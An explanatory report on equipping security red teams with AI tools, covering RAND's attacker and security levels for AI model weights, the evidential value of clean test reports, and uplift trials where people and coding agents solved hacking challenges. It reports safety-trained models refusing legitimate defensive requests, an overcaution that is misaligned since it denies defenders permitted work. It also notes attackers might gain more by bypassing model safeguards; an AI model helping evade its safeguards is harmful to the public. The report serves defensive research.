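# Equipping Security Red Teams with Current AI Tools

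## Penetration tests, red teams and the protection levels they are meant to check

Companies that develop advanced AI models hold files and knowledge that criminals, competitors and foreign governments have reason to steal. Like banks and power companies, they pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses they find. The security industry calls these specialists penetration testers, or a red team when they act as an attacker over a longer period and in secret from most of the staff. Their results are evidence of what a real attacker could have done, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the testers resemble the attacker. AI models that can find and exploit software flaws have made this resemblance harder to judge, because testers and attackers may not have the same models. If the attacker has better tools than the testers, a test may show less about how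 well the company's defences would hold.

### How the tests work

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, within an agreed scope and time, to find weaknesses that can be exploited. *Penetration Testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes one definition in which evaluators "mimic real-world attacks" and another in which assessors work "under specific constraints". Both are accurate, but the constraints limit how closely a test can mimic a real attack. The testers look for flaws such as outdated software or careless permissions, exploit some of them to show that they matter, and report what they found, how they used it, how serious it is and how to repair it.

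Penetration tests differ in how much the testers know at the start. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* distinguishes black-box tests, in which the tester receives only the identity of the target, from white-box tests, in which the tester also gets documentation, source code and network diagrams. In a grey-box test, which lies between the two, the tester might have an ordinary user's account and little else.

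A red team exercise is a longer, goal-driven simulated attack that also tests whether the defenders notice and respond. The goal might be to copy a particular file from a particular server without raising the alarm. NIST's *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) describes such secret exercises as covert testing, in which senior management approves the test but the IT staff are not told. Sometimes a trusted third party stands by to prevent a full response to a drill. Covert testing is slower and more expensive than open testing, but NIST judges it a better indication of everyday security. The red team's report is a chronological account of the route the team took, when the defenders saw something, and what they did next. It will not name every weakness, because a team that finds one way in has little reason to look for others.

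Adversary emulation is a red team exercise that copies the known methods of a particular kind of attacker, such as a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service. Its report shows which of those methods the defenders blocked, which they only detected and which they missed. Financial regulators use a similar exercise, the threat-led test, which is run on live systems and bases its scenario on intelligence about the attackers an institution faces. An emulation can copy only methods that someone has seen and recorded. National security experts told RAND, a US research organisation, for its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

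An assumed breach test starts with the testers already inside the network. The client gives them an ordinary employee's account, or a foothold on one machine, and they try to gain administrator privileges or reach whatever the company values most. In 2008 NIST described much the same method as internal testing, in which the assessor acts as a trusted insider or as an attacker who has already got past the outer defences. This saves the testers weeks of trying to get in, but the result does not show how hard getting in would have been.

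### What testers may not do

Unlike attackers, testers work under rules of engagement, a written agreement they make with the client before the work starts. It covers what testers may touch, how and when they may do so, and who can stop them.

The most obvious difference between testers and attackers is time. A penetration test often lasts days or weeks and a red team exercise several months, after which the contract ends. An attacker can wait for a new flaw to appear in a product the company uses, or for an employee to make a mistake.

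Scope matters as much, because a company can authorise attacks only on what it owns, and much of what an attacker could use belongs to others. RAND gives the example of the breach at LastPass, a maker of password managers, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. Few rules of engagement would let a tester attack an employee's personal computer, a supplier, a cloud provider or the private email accounts of staff.

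The law also limits testers. Their actions are legal because the client has consented to them, and in most countries the same actions without consent are crimes. Testers do not bribe or blackmail employees as part of a test, although both appear in RAND's list of ways to steal a model. Attackers who work for a state may have its legal protection, since RAND counts "legal cover" among the resources that a government gives its own operators.

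Lastly, testers must avoid doing harm. NIST advises using skilled assessors, keeping full logs, working outside office hours and, where possible, testing duplicates of the live systems. It also allows clients to exclude techniques known to crash systems. Testers must protect the data they gather, which reveals the client's weaknesses, and destroy it once it is no longer needed. These precautions are sensible, but each makes the test a little less like a real attack. NIST itself cautions that testing does not comprehensively evaluate an organisation's security, so a clean report means only that this team found no way in under these rules and in the time it had.

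### What an AI developer has to protect

The obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. Producing them takes enormous amounts of computing, data and research. RAND cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a stolen copy is much cheaper. The thief needs the model's architecture, which might be possible to work out from the weights, and some computing power, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The developer's safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do for its users, no longer apply to the stolen copy. None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. For models that stay private,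 the loss is permanent, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked.

The weights of a large model fill terabytes, which helps the defender because a company can watch for copies leaving and limit how fast data flows out.

Research insights have no such protection. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's extension of the 2024 work, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They report that, in language models from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a sentence or two and could leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights give a thief one model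 to use, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. A small criminal group would probably have to sell the method.

The rest are internal systems, including source code, staff accounts, researchers' computers and the software that controls access. Thieves mostly want these as a way to reach the weights and insights. One forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server can undo much of the security work done elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include the company's own AI tools, since a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might show users material they have no permission to see.

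### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 report therefore defines two five-step scales. The operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, describe attackers by the people, skill, time, money, infrastructure and access behind a single operation. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection needed against attackers of the same-numbered capacity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged.

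| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Who this covers | The paired security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Many professional hackers; able groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
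| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with few resources but real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions |
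| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

The wording of the last column is deliberately weaker towards the bottom. RAND describes the capacities as thresholds along a continuum, and its levels rest on expert judgement. The team interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins. With the specialists' help, it scored how feasible each was for each kind of attacker on a scale of one to five. The team assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the attack it stops became feasible. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. At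 the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND did not prescribe a level for any company.

SL1 and SL2 are ordinary good security practice. SL1 includes multifactor login and software updates within about two weeks, and SL2 keeps weights on servers and off laptops. From SL3 upwards the measures begin to interfere with work. Even authorised researchers reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult, and the company maintains two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four such layers and a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight, with the weights on an isolated network except when the model is serving users. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought that reaching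 it would probably take help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, though the design requires limited connectivity and fixed software.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the same five attackers and add a parallel set of levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5. A company might choose level four for its weights and level two for its insights if it judged the weights to be the more likely target. The specialists they consulted worried most about spies, planted job candidates and employees who talk too freely, and a test confined to computer networks would miss most of these threats.

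Each of the 2024 levels also has its own testing requirements. At SL1 the company's security staff look for flaws at least once a year. SL2 requires a penetration test by an accredited outside firm before anyone regards the system as secure. For SL3 the company must test continuously and also hire an elite external red team that "can effectively simulate an actor with the relevant capabilities". That team gets substantial funding, the system's design and source code, employee credentials so that it can play the insider, and any other access that would let it test more of the system. It attacks each layer of defence separately, and a failure in any layer counts as a failure of the whole system. The SL4 red team must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and testers also start from the server that holds the weights and try to smuggle data out. SL5 adds an active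 search for zero-days, flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered.

These requirements and the definitions of the five attackers don't include AI tools. That omission was reasonable in 2024, and RAND did warn that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially over time. In a later essay for IFP, a Washington policy institute, some of the same researchers wrote of less-resourced adversaries who "will be increasingly empowered by AI models themselves". *Attacker capacity*, meaning what an attacker can do given skill, money, time, access and tools, therefore has to include AI.

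NIST's catalogue of security controls already states, in *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, that red team exercises work best when the testers have knowledge of and experience with "current adversarial tactics, techniques, procedures, and tools". Read strictly, RAND's requirement that an SL3 red team be able to simulate the relevant attacker implies the same. But an assessor could tick every item on RAND's list, including the team's credentials, experience, funding and access to code, even if the team's AI tools were weaker than those of the criminals it was simulating.

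## Why a test with weaker tools than the attacker's can understate risk

RAND wants an SL3 red team to be able to simulate the attacker it stands in for, and the reason applies to any security test. Whether an attacker would fail where the testers failed depends on how the attacker compares with them. Applied to AI, this becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Attackers use AI of some strength.
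2. AI changes which routes into a system attackers find, or how quickly and cheaply they find them.
3. The testers lack AI of that strength, or don't use it.
4. A failed search is evidence that nothing is there only to the extent that the search would have found it.

If all four hold, a clean report is weaker evidence about attackers with AI than about attackers without it.

### Who makes the argument and who resists it

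In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026), who heads Google's red teams, calls attackers who use AI agents "the biggest blind spot" for today's defenders. He recommends that other red teams build their own agent to simulate the tools and techniques of real attackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends that defenders train AI models to attack, inside isolated and audited cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). *AI-powered Red Teaming*, from Adobe's in-house team, makes a milder case that red teams should use AI because the adversaries whose methods they copy use it. The bluntest is *When a former UK Government cyber operations chief says AI is "limitless"*, from CovertSwarm, a company that sells red teaming. It says a client whose red team isn't keeping pace with AI is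 "not testing against real threats". None of the four estimates how much a conventional test would miss.

Skeptics mostly doubt that AI can yet do the difficult part of an attack. Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the testing company Cobalt, says in IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* that AI helps with many testing tasks but that the real threats tend to lie in narrow gaps. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raises a different objection in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, saying that criminals can't give an agent broad access and leave it unsupervised, because an agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence behind can get its operator arrested.

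### How far the premises hold

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that attackers are "almost certainly already using AI" to enhance their existing techniques. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Talos, Cisco's threat research group, of prompts and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online. In the study, hackers of all skill levels used AI, mostly closed commercial models, to develop attacks and find software flaws. The sample overrepresents careless hackers, since careful ones don't leave their logs in public.

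It is harder to establish how much AI changes the result of an attack, and experiments with people, simulated networks and live networks each measure part of it. The clearest gains so far are in finding software flaws. The Hacker News' *When Vibe Hacking Turns AI into the Junior Hacker* (2026) claims that AI is collapsing the old ranking of attackers by skill, because a novice can now get in minutes an explanation of a new flaw that once took weeks to work out. If so, an OC2 attacker on RAND's scale, one capable person with a few weeks and $10,000, could do some of what used to take an OC3 team. They probably could not do all of it, as the same article concedes that complex intrusions still demand expert judgement and persistence.

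The premise about testers needs the most qualification. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) summarises a survey of 62 testing providers in 19 countries by CREST, an industry body for security testing companies. It found that 69% use AI in their penetration tests, but mainly for supporting tasks. In CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, the figures are 47% for reporting, 44% for scanning and only 9% for autonomous, agent-based testing. A Cobalt survey reported by IT Brew found that 98% of testers used AI at least a little, but only 2% were comfortable letting it turn a known exploit into a multi-step attack without supervision.

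Testers who have weaker tools than attackers have them partly out of caution and partly for lack of access. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found, using prompts from a student cyber defence competition, that models trained for safety tend to refuse legitimate defensive requests that contain the vocabulary of attack. But some testers do have strong tools. Armadin, which offers continuous AI red teaming, told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. That is the company's own claim, and its co-founder also called those benchmarks useless. Whether testers lack the attacker's tools therefore depends on which testers a company hires.

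### What a clean report is worth

Test sensitivity is the chance that a test finds a route a given kind of attacker could use, if one exists. To illustrate why it matters, suppose that, before any test, there is a 60% chance that a company's systems contain a route a particular attacker could use. Testers with weak tools would find an existing route 30% of the time, and testers with strong tools 80%.

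Of 100 such companies, 60 have a usable route and 40 have none. The weak testers find the route at 18 of the 60 and miss it at 42, so they write 82 clean reports, counting the 40 companies with no route. A company with a clean report from this team therefore still has a 51% chance (42/82) of having a usable route. The strong testers miss the route at only 12 companies and write 52 clean reports, which lowers the chance to 23% (12/52).

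In general, if q is the prior chance that a route exists and d is the test sensitivity, the chance that a route remains after a clean report is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

The top line is the chance that a route exists and the testers miss it. The bottom line is the chance of a clean report for either reason, q(1 − d) + (1 − q), which simplifies to 1 − qd. With other invented priors, the same two teams give these results:

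| Chance of a usable route before the test | After a clean report from the weak team | After a clean report from the strong team |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 60% | 51% | 23% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% |

If a company was very likely to have a usable attack route before the test, it more likely than not still has one even if the strong team finds none. A company that expects attackers from the top of RAND's scale is in this position.

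A weak test misleads readers only if they mistake it for a strong one. In the 60% case, a reader who knows the test was weak correctly concludes that the risk has fallen from 60% to 51%, while a reader who thinks it was strong believes 23%. The mistake is easy to make because a clean report looks the same whichever team wrote it. Findings don't have this problem, because if testers with poor tools get in, an attacker with better ones could too.

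A test's sensitivity also depends on the attacker. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the company has a route an attacker without AI could use, and the testers would find 60% of such routes. After a clean report, there is still a 21% chance that such a route exists. An attacker with AI can use more routes, and the testers would find a smaller share of them. Using the earlier figures for this attacker, a 60% chance that a route exists and a 30% chance that the testers would find it, the chance that a route exists after a clean report is 51%.

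Repeating the weak test doesn't solve the problem, because attempts by the same people with the same tools aren't independent. If they were, five clean reports in a row from the weak team would bring the risk down to about 20%, slightly better than one from the strong team. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models repeated testing formally. If there are N possible attacks and each round has at least some positive minimum chance, ε, of finding each remaining gap, the chance that any gap survives t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero. But if the testers' tools can't find a certain kind of flaw at all, ε is zero for that flaw, and more rounds with the same tools won't find it.

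A test's sensitivity depends on its scope as well as its tools. Kaplan, in *The next evolution of the penetration test must include agentic AI*, cites industry research in which organisations tested only 32% of their attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to get in through. Kaplan runs Synack, which sells testing, so he has an interest in the figure. If it is right, and if usable routes are spread evenly across the surface, even flawless testers with the best AI would find at most 32% of them. An organisation in that position would gain more from widening the scope than from improving the tools.

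### Can anyone measure test sensitivity?

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until one makes it misbehave. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes visiting a company whose fuzzer helped to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and researchers decided when to stop mostly from experience. Böhme proposes a method from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species they haven't seen from how many they have seen only once. If a fuzzer has tried n inputs, and f₁ kinds of program behaviour have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input produces something new is roughly f₁/n. With a million inputs and 20 such behaviours (invented numbers), that is one in 50,000. A crash would count as something new, so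 if none has occurred, the figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

A tester might stop there, but an attacker who can run a million more inputs a day should expect something new about 20 times on the first day, though most of it would be harmless. Böhme therefore limits the assurance to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. The estimate also covers only errors that the tool can detect. A fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss an input that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers without causing a crash.

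Even this is disputed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, and concludes that it is unclear what to believe about the remaining flaws. It also considers a related method, in which ecologists catch fish from a lake twice and count how many turn up both times, but rejects it for software because it is hard to tell whether two crashes come from the same flaw. A network with staff, suppliers and passwords is harder to sample than one program, so nobody has measured real equivalents of the 30% and 80% in the example. A client can still judge whether the testers' skill, time, access and tools roughly match those of the attacker in question.

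### Routes, time and number of targets

AI can help an attacker find routes people would miss, do the same work faster, or attack more targets at once. Tests differ in how well they capture each of these benefits.

If AI lets an attacker find a flaw that no human on the testing team would have found, giving the team more days to test won't help much.

A lack of time is easier to make up for, because where AI only speeds up work that testers could do by hand, the client can buy a longer test. Adobe's red team reports that AI cut the time it spends researching adversaries' behaviour by 30%, and that it used the time saved to run an additional test. A team without AI could pay more people to run the same extra test.

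A single test of one organisation hardly measures how many targets an attacker will try. Zhuo and colleagues consider an attacker who seeks profit from many victims and can tolerate failing at most of them because each attempt costs so little. The number of targets doesn't affect whether a route into this organisation exists, but it does affect the chance that someone will look for one. Suppose that after a clean report there is still a 51% chance of a usable route, and that any capable person who tries will find it. If there is a 5% chance each year that such a person tries, the yearly risk of a break-in is about 2.6%. If cheap automation raises that chance to 40%, the risk rises to about 20% with no change in the report.

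Capable attackers already have good reason to target a developer of advanced AI, so automation may not add many more. But the developer's suppliers and its employees' home computers are less obvious targets, and automated mass attacks could reach them by accident. In one stage of the LastPass breach, the attacker compromised an employee's home computer, which most rules of engagement would put off limits to a red team.

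### Objections and replies

Clients can give testers advantages that attackers lack, such as source code, network diagrams, an employee's password or an assumed breach test. These can make up for weaker tools when they remove the same obstacle that AI would have helped the attacker past. For example, an attacker might use AI to work out how an undocumented network fits together, but testers who have the diagram don't need to. Extra access doesn't make up for weaker tools when testers have more material than they can get through. Anyone can read the code of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the internet, and it is among the most heavily audited in existence. Yet according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, an AI system from the company AISLE found all 12 of the flaws announced in OpenSSL's January 2026 release,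 and others that had been there for years. A flaw in code isn't always a usable route into a company, but the case shows that access to code doesn't make up for lacking the capacity to search it.

Another objection is that a test should copy the likely attacker, who may not be the strongest one. Adversary emulation is meant to do this, and a company that tests itself against an unrealistically strong attacker will spend money in the wrong places. Fabian partly supports this objection, saying that attackers who pick their targets carefully hesitate to hand critical steps to unpredictable agents, which make noise and can lose them access they worked hard to get. Ransomware gangs, by contrast, will readily give up some precision for volume.

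If good intelligence shows a company's likely attackers work by hand, testers who work by hand are a fair match. But Fabian says little is yet known about what attackers are building, and expected in August 2026 that open-weight models would match the cyber abilities of that month's leading models within 6 to 12 months. A company that relies on a test result for a year needs to consider the attackers it is likely to face during that year. Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers tend to adopt automation quickly once it lowers their costs, even when it is unreliable, and that automating part of the work is enough to matter. Their reasoning fits mass crime better than the theft of one company's model weights. Even so, a careful spy who won't run an AI agent in the victim's network could still use AI to look for flaws in a copy of the same software on their own computers, where the victim wouldn't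 detect it.

Many breaches need no AI. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the NCSC's view that most organisations should put fixing known flaws and controlling access ahead of hunting for new flaws with AI, and that finding more flaws can even make security worse if nobody has a process for dealing with them. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that the British government told businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. A company whose last test produced a long list of unfixed problems doesn't need stronger testers yet, since they would only lengthen the list. The case for stronger testers is better once a company has fixed the basics and wants to know what its clean report means. AI can also help find simple weaknesses.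 Fabian says that agents excel at spotting weak passwords, credentials left on disk and accounts with too many privileges. An attacker needs no AI to use a forgotten password, but finding one among thousands of machines is tedious work that a human team may run out of time to do.

A red team exercise also measures whether the defenders notice and respond, and it can do so with any working route, including one the client supplies. A human red team is an excellent test of this against a slow, stealthy human attacker, but the result is less useful if the real attack would run at a different speed. Fabian warns that agents often reach their goal before a human analyst has reviewed the alert. Suppose that analysts look at an alert within 40 minutes on average. They would stop a red team that needs three hours to get from its first foothold to the files it wants, but they would be too late for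 an agent that needs twenty minutes. The company would pass the human exercise and still be vulnerable to the agent. A human exercise can also overstate the risk from AI, because if agents are as noisy as Fabian suggests, a patient human team may be harder to catch than an AI-driven attack. This is most likely where the defences block an intruder automatically, since the outcome then doesn't depend on how quickly anyone reads an alert.

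Finally, AI tools produce false findings. *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said*, a survey of 158 practitioners by the testing company Pentest-Tools.com, reports that 87.8% of those who use AI to generate findings say the results need significant manual checking. *Putting Frontier AI to the Test* (Reid, 2026) describes a pilot in which an advanced model still needed experts to separate true flaws from false ones. Checking takes time away from testing. If an AI tool produces 200 suspected flaws and each takes half an hour to check, the checking takes 100 hours, more than one tester has in a ten-day engagement. In such a case, AI could lower the test's sensitivity.

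The attacker gets false leads as well, but can discard them carelessly, because a failed attempt does the attacker little harm and nobody expects a report. A tester has to be right about each finding, and may also trust a tool that wrongly reports no flaws, which Jones's respondents describe as false confidence. This objection therefore counts against giving AI to testers who lack the time or skill to check its results, but it doesn't make a clean report from testers without AI any more reassuring.

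## Controlled experiments: people attacking with and without AI

The case for giving testers better tools depends on AI making a difference to what attackers can do. The most direct way to find out is to set people the same hacking tasks, let only some of them use AI, and compare the results. Researchers use the term uplift for how much better or faster people do a task with an AI model than without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing AI models, and that most are randomised controlled trials. People who choose to use AI may differ in skill or enthusiasm from people who don't, and random assignment tends to even out those differences.

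The same uplift can look large or small depending on whether researchers report it in percentage points or as a relative increase. Suppose 20% of people finish a task without AI and 38% finish it with AI. The uplift is 18 percentage points, or a 90% relative increase. If the figures were 60% and 78%, the uplift would still be 18 points, but the relative increase would be only 30%.

### RAND's trial with 157 people

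The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people below expert level carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. About half of the 157 participants could use AI, and the rest could not. The researchers divided all the participants by skill into novices and a technical group, some of whom had a cybersecurity background.

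The participants worked on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a complete attack broken into a series of questions. The chains covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI group used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots. The models gave advice, and the participants carried out the attacks themselves.

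Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most estimates for whole chains were not statistically significant.

The published summary doesn't include confidence intervals or the number of people in each tier, but a rough calculation shows how uncertain such figures are. Suppose half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 30% finished without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the 18-point uplift would run from about −3 to +39 points. The 13-point gap in uplift between novices and technical participants would be even less certain, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way for groups of that size. A trial would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting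 an 18-point uplift.

So AI may have provided a fairly large uplift that the trial was too small to confirm. The trial also could not detect much on the harder chains, because when almost nobody can finish a task even with help, completion rates show no uplift, however useful the help was along the way. The results for individual questions are more informative, and they show that novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on, and it helped them less with the later steps. Professional testers already have the basic skills, so they need this kind of uplift least.

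Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures cover only the people who finished, so the groups being compared may differ despite randomisation. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would raise the AI group's average, and the true speedup for novices would be more than 2.2 times.

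Models refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer. The trial therefore tested the models with their safeguards in place, and an attacker who bypassed the safeguards might have gained more. Testers working for a client face the same refusals unless a developer gives them special access.

### The same challenges with a coding agent

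Some of the same RAND researchers then gave the challenges to newer models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write and run programs and decide what to do next from the results. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when a process got stuck.

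| | Trial with people | Re-test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| How people used the AI | As a chatbot | As a coding agent |
| Who did the work | The participant | The agent, with a person dealing with stuck processes |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Result on the harder chains | Nearly everyone failed | The agent solved them |
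| Comparison group | People without AI | None |

The models, the software around them and the division of labour all changed at once, so the re-test can't show which change mattered most. To separate their effects, researchers would have to test the new models as chatbots and the old models as agents. The software, called a scaffold, gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and there is some evidence that it matters a great deal. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a model that came 15th out of 18 in Booz Allen's hacking tests, then rivalled the leader once the consultancy added an attack scaffold.

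The re-test also did not measure uplift, which would have required comparing people working with the agent to people working without it. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, but no novice in the study tried. The researchers knew that each target had a solution and could probably recognise a stuck process more easily than a beginner. Their narrower claim is much safer because the earlier trial provides a rough baseline. People failed in eight hours and an agent succeeded in one, and small differences in set-up can't explain a gap that wide.

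The time and cost figures are slightly too favourable because, in one case, a model used what a different model had already done to the target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues take this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. Red teams can also leave changes behind that help the next intruder.

The challenges also had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues say that evaluations now need people who can detect and counter an attack. A company's security staff might stop an agent that would have solved the same problem undisturbed. The re-test was cheap, though, taking only 2% of the budget that RAND assigns to an OC1 hobbyist. The attacker wouldn't have to depend on Anthropic for long, because in AISI's tests of narrow cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6,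 which came out four months earlier.

### Studies that include experts

RAND's participants were not professional testers, whose results clients rely on. The few controlled studies that include experts used either old models or tasks that differ from a penetration test.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with 62 Meta employees, half of them offensive security experts. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with access to search engines but no AI model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

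Every participant at Meta did the stage without AI first, which could have skewed the results in either direction. People may have learned something in the first hour that helped them in the second, but some were short of time because the second hour ran into their meetings. With so few participants and such varied results, the study could have detected only a large effect. It suggests that a 2024 chatbot did not transform experts' work, but provides little evidence about newer ones.

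*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Testers and attackers both do this when they look for flaws in commercial software. In the experiment, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, with AI help on one of them, chosen at random. The researchers watched 109 hours of work and scored the participants' written explanations of the programs.

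AI help raised the novices' rate of comprehension, their score divided by the time they took, by about 98%, which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained almost nothing. The model helped people recognise standard algorithms up to 2.4 times faster, but it also invented flaws, and some experts did worse as a result. Participants classed themselves as novices or experts, and they could read the programs but not run them. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) lists GPT-4o as the default model in its table of study settings, so this is again evidence about an older chatbot.

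In the follow-up, *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine models working as agents, five times each. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored within one point out of seven of the best group of human participants. The other six models were less consistent. The follow-up has the same weakness as RAND's study. It had no group of people working with the agents, so it could not show whether an expert with an agent does better than an expert or an agent alone.

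A much larger comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports results for 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate across all participants, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. Hack The Box reports solve rates of 27% for the top AI teams and 16% for the top human teams. The best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, though the top AI teams were several times faster.

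These results fit the pattern of smaller gains at higher skill, but the contest was not a randomised experiment. Teams chose whether to register as human or AI teams, and people who enter a contest with a working AI agent may be better prepared than the average entrant. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately, the comparison at the top includes only six AI teams. The company also sells security training, so it has an interest in how people interpret the result.

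Two other studies involved professionals but did not compare their performance with and without AI. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents to ten professionals in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. The research firm Lyptus had ten security experts help measure how long a task an AI model can complete, in a study summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

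No published trial appears to have randomly assigned working penetration testers or red teamers to attack with or without a current AI agent. That comparison matters most here because it would show how much a professional test loses when the testers lack such tools. Experts might gain little, as they did with GPT-4o, if they already know most of what the model can tell them. They might also gain a lot, because an agent can do work as well as give advice. An expert could leave it to search hundreds of machines overnight and spend the next day on the most promising leads. The older studies can't show which is true, because their participants had nothing that could work unattended.

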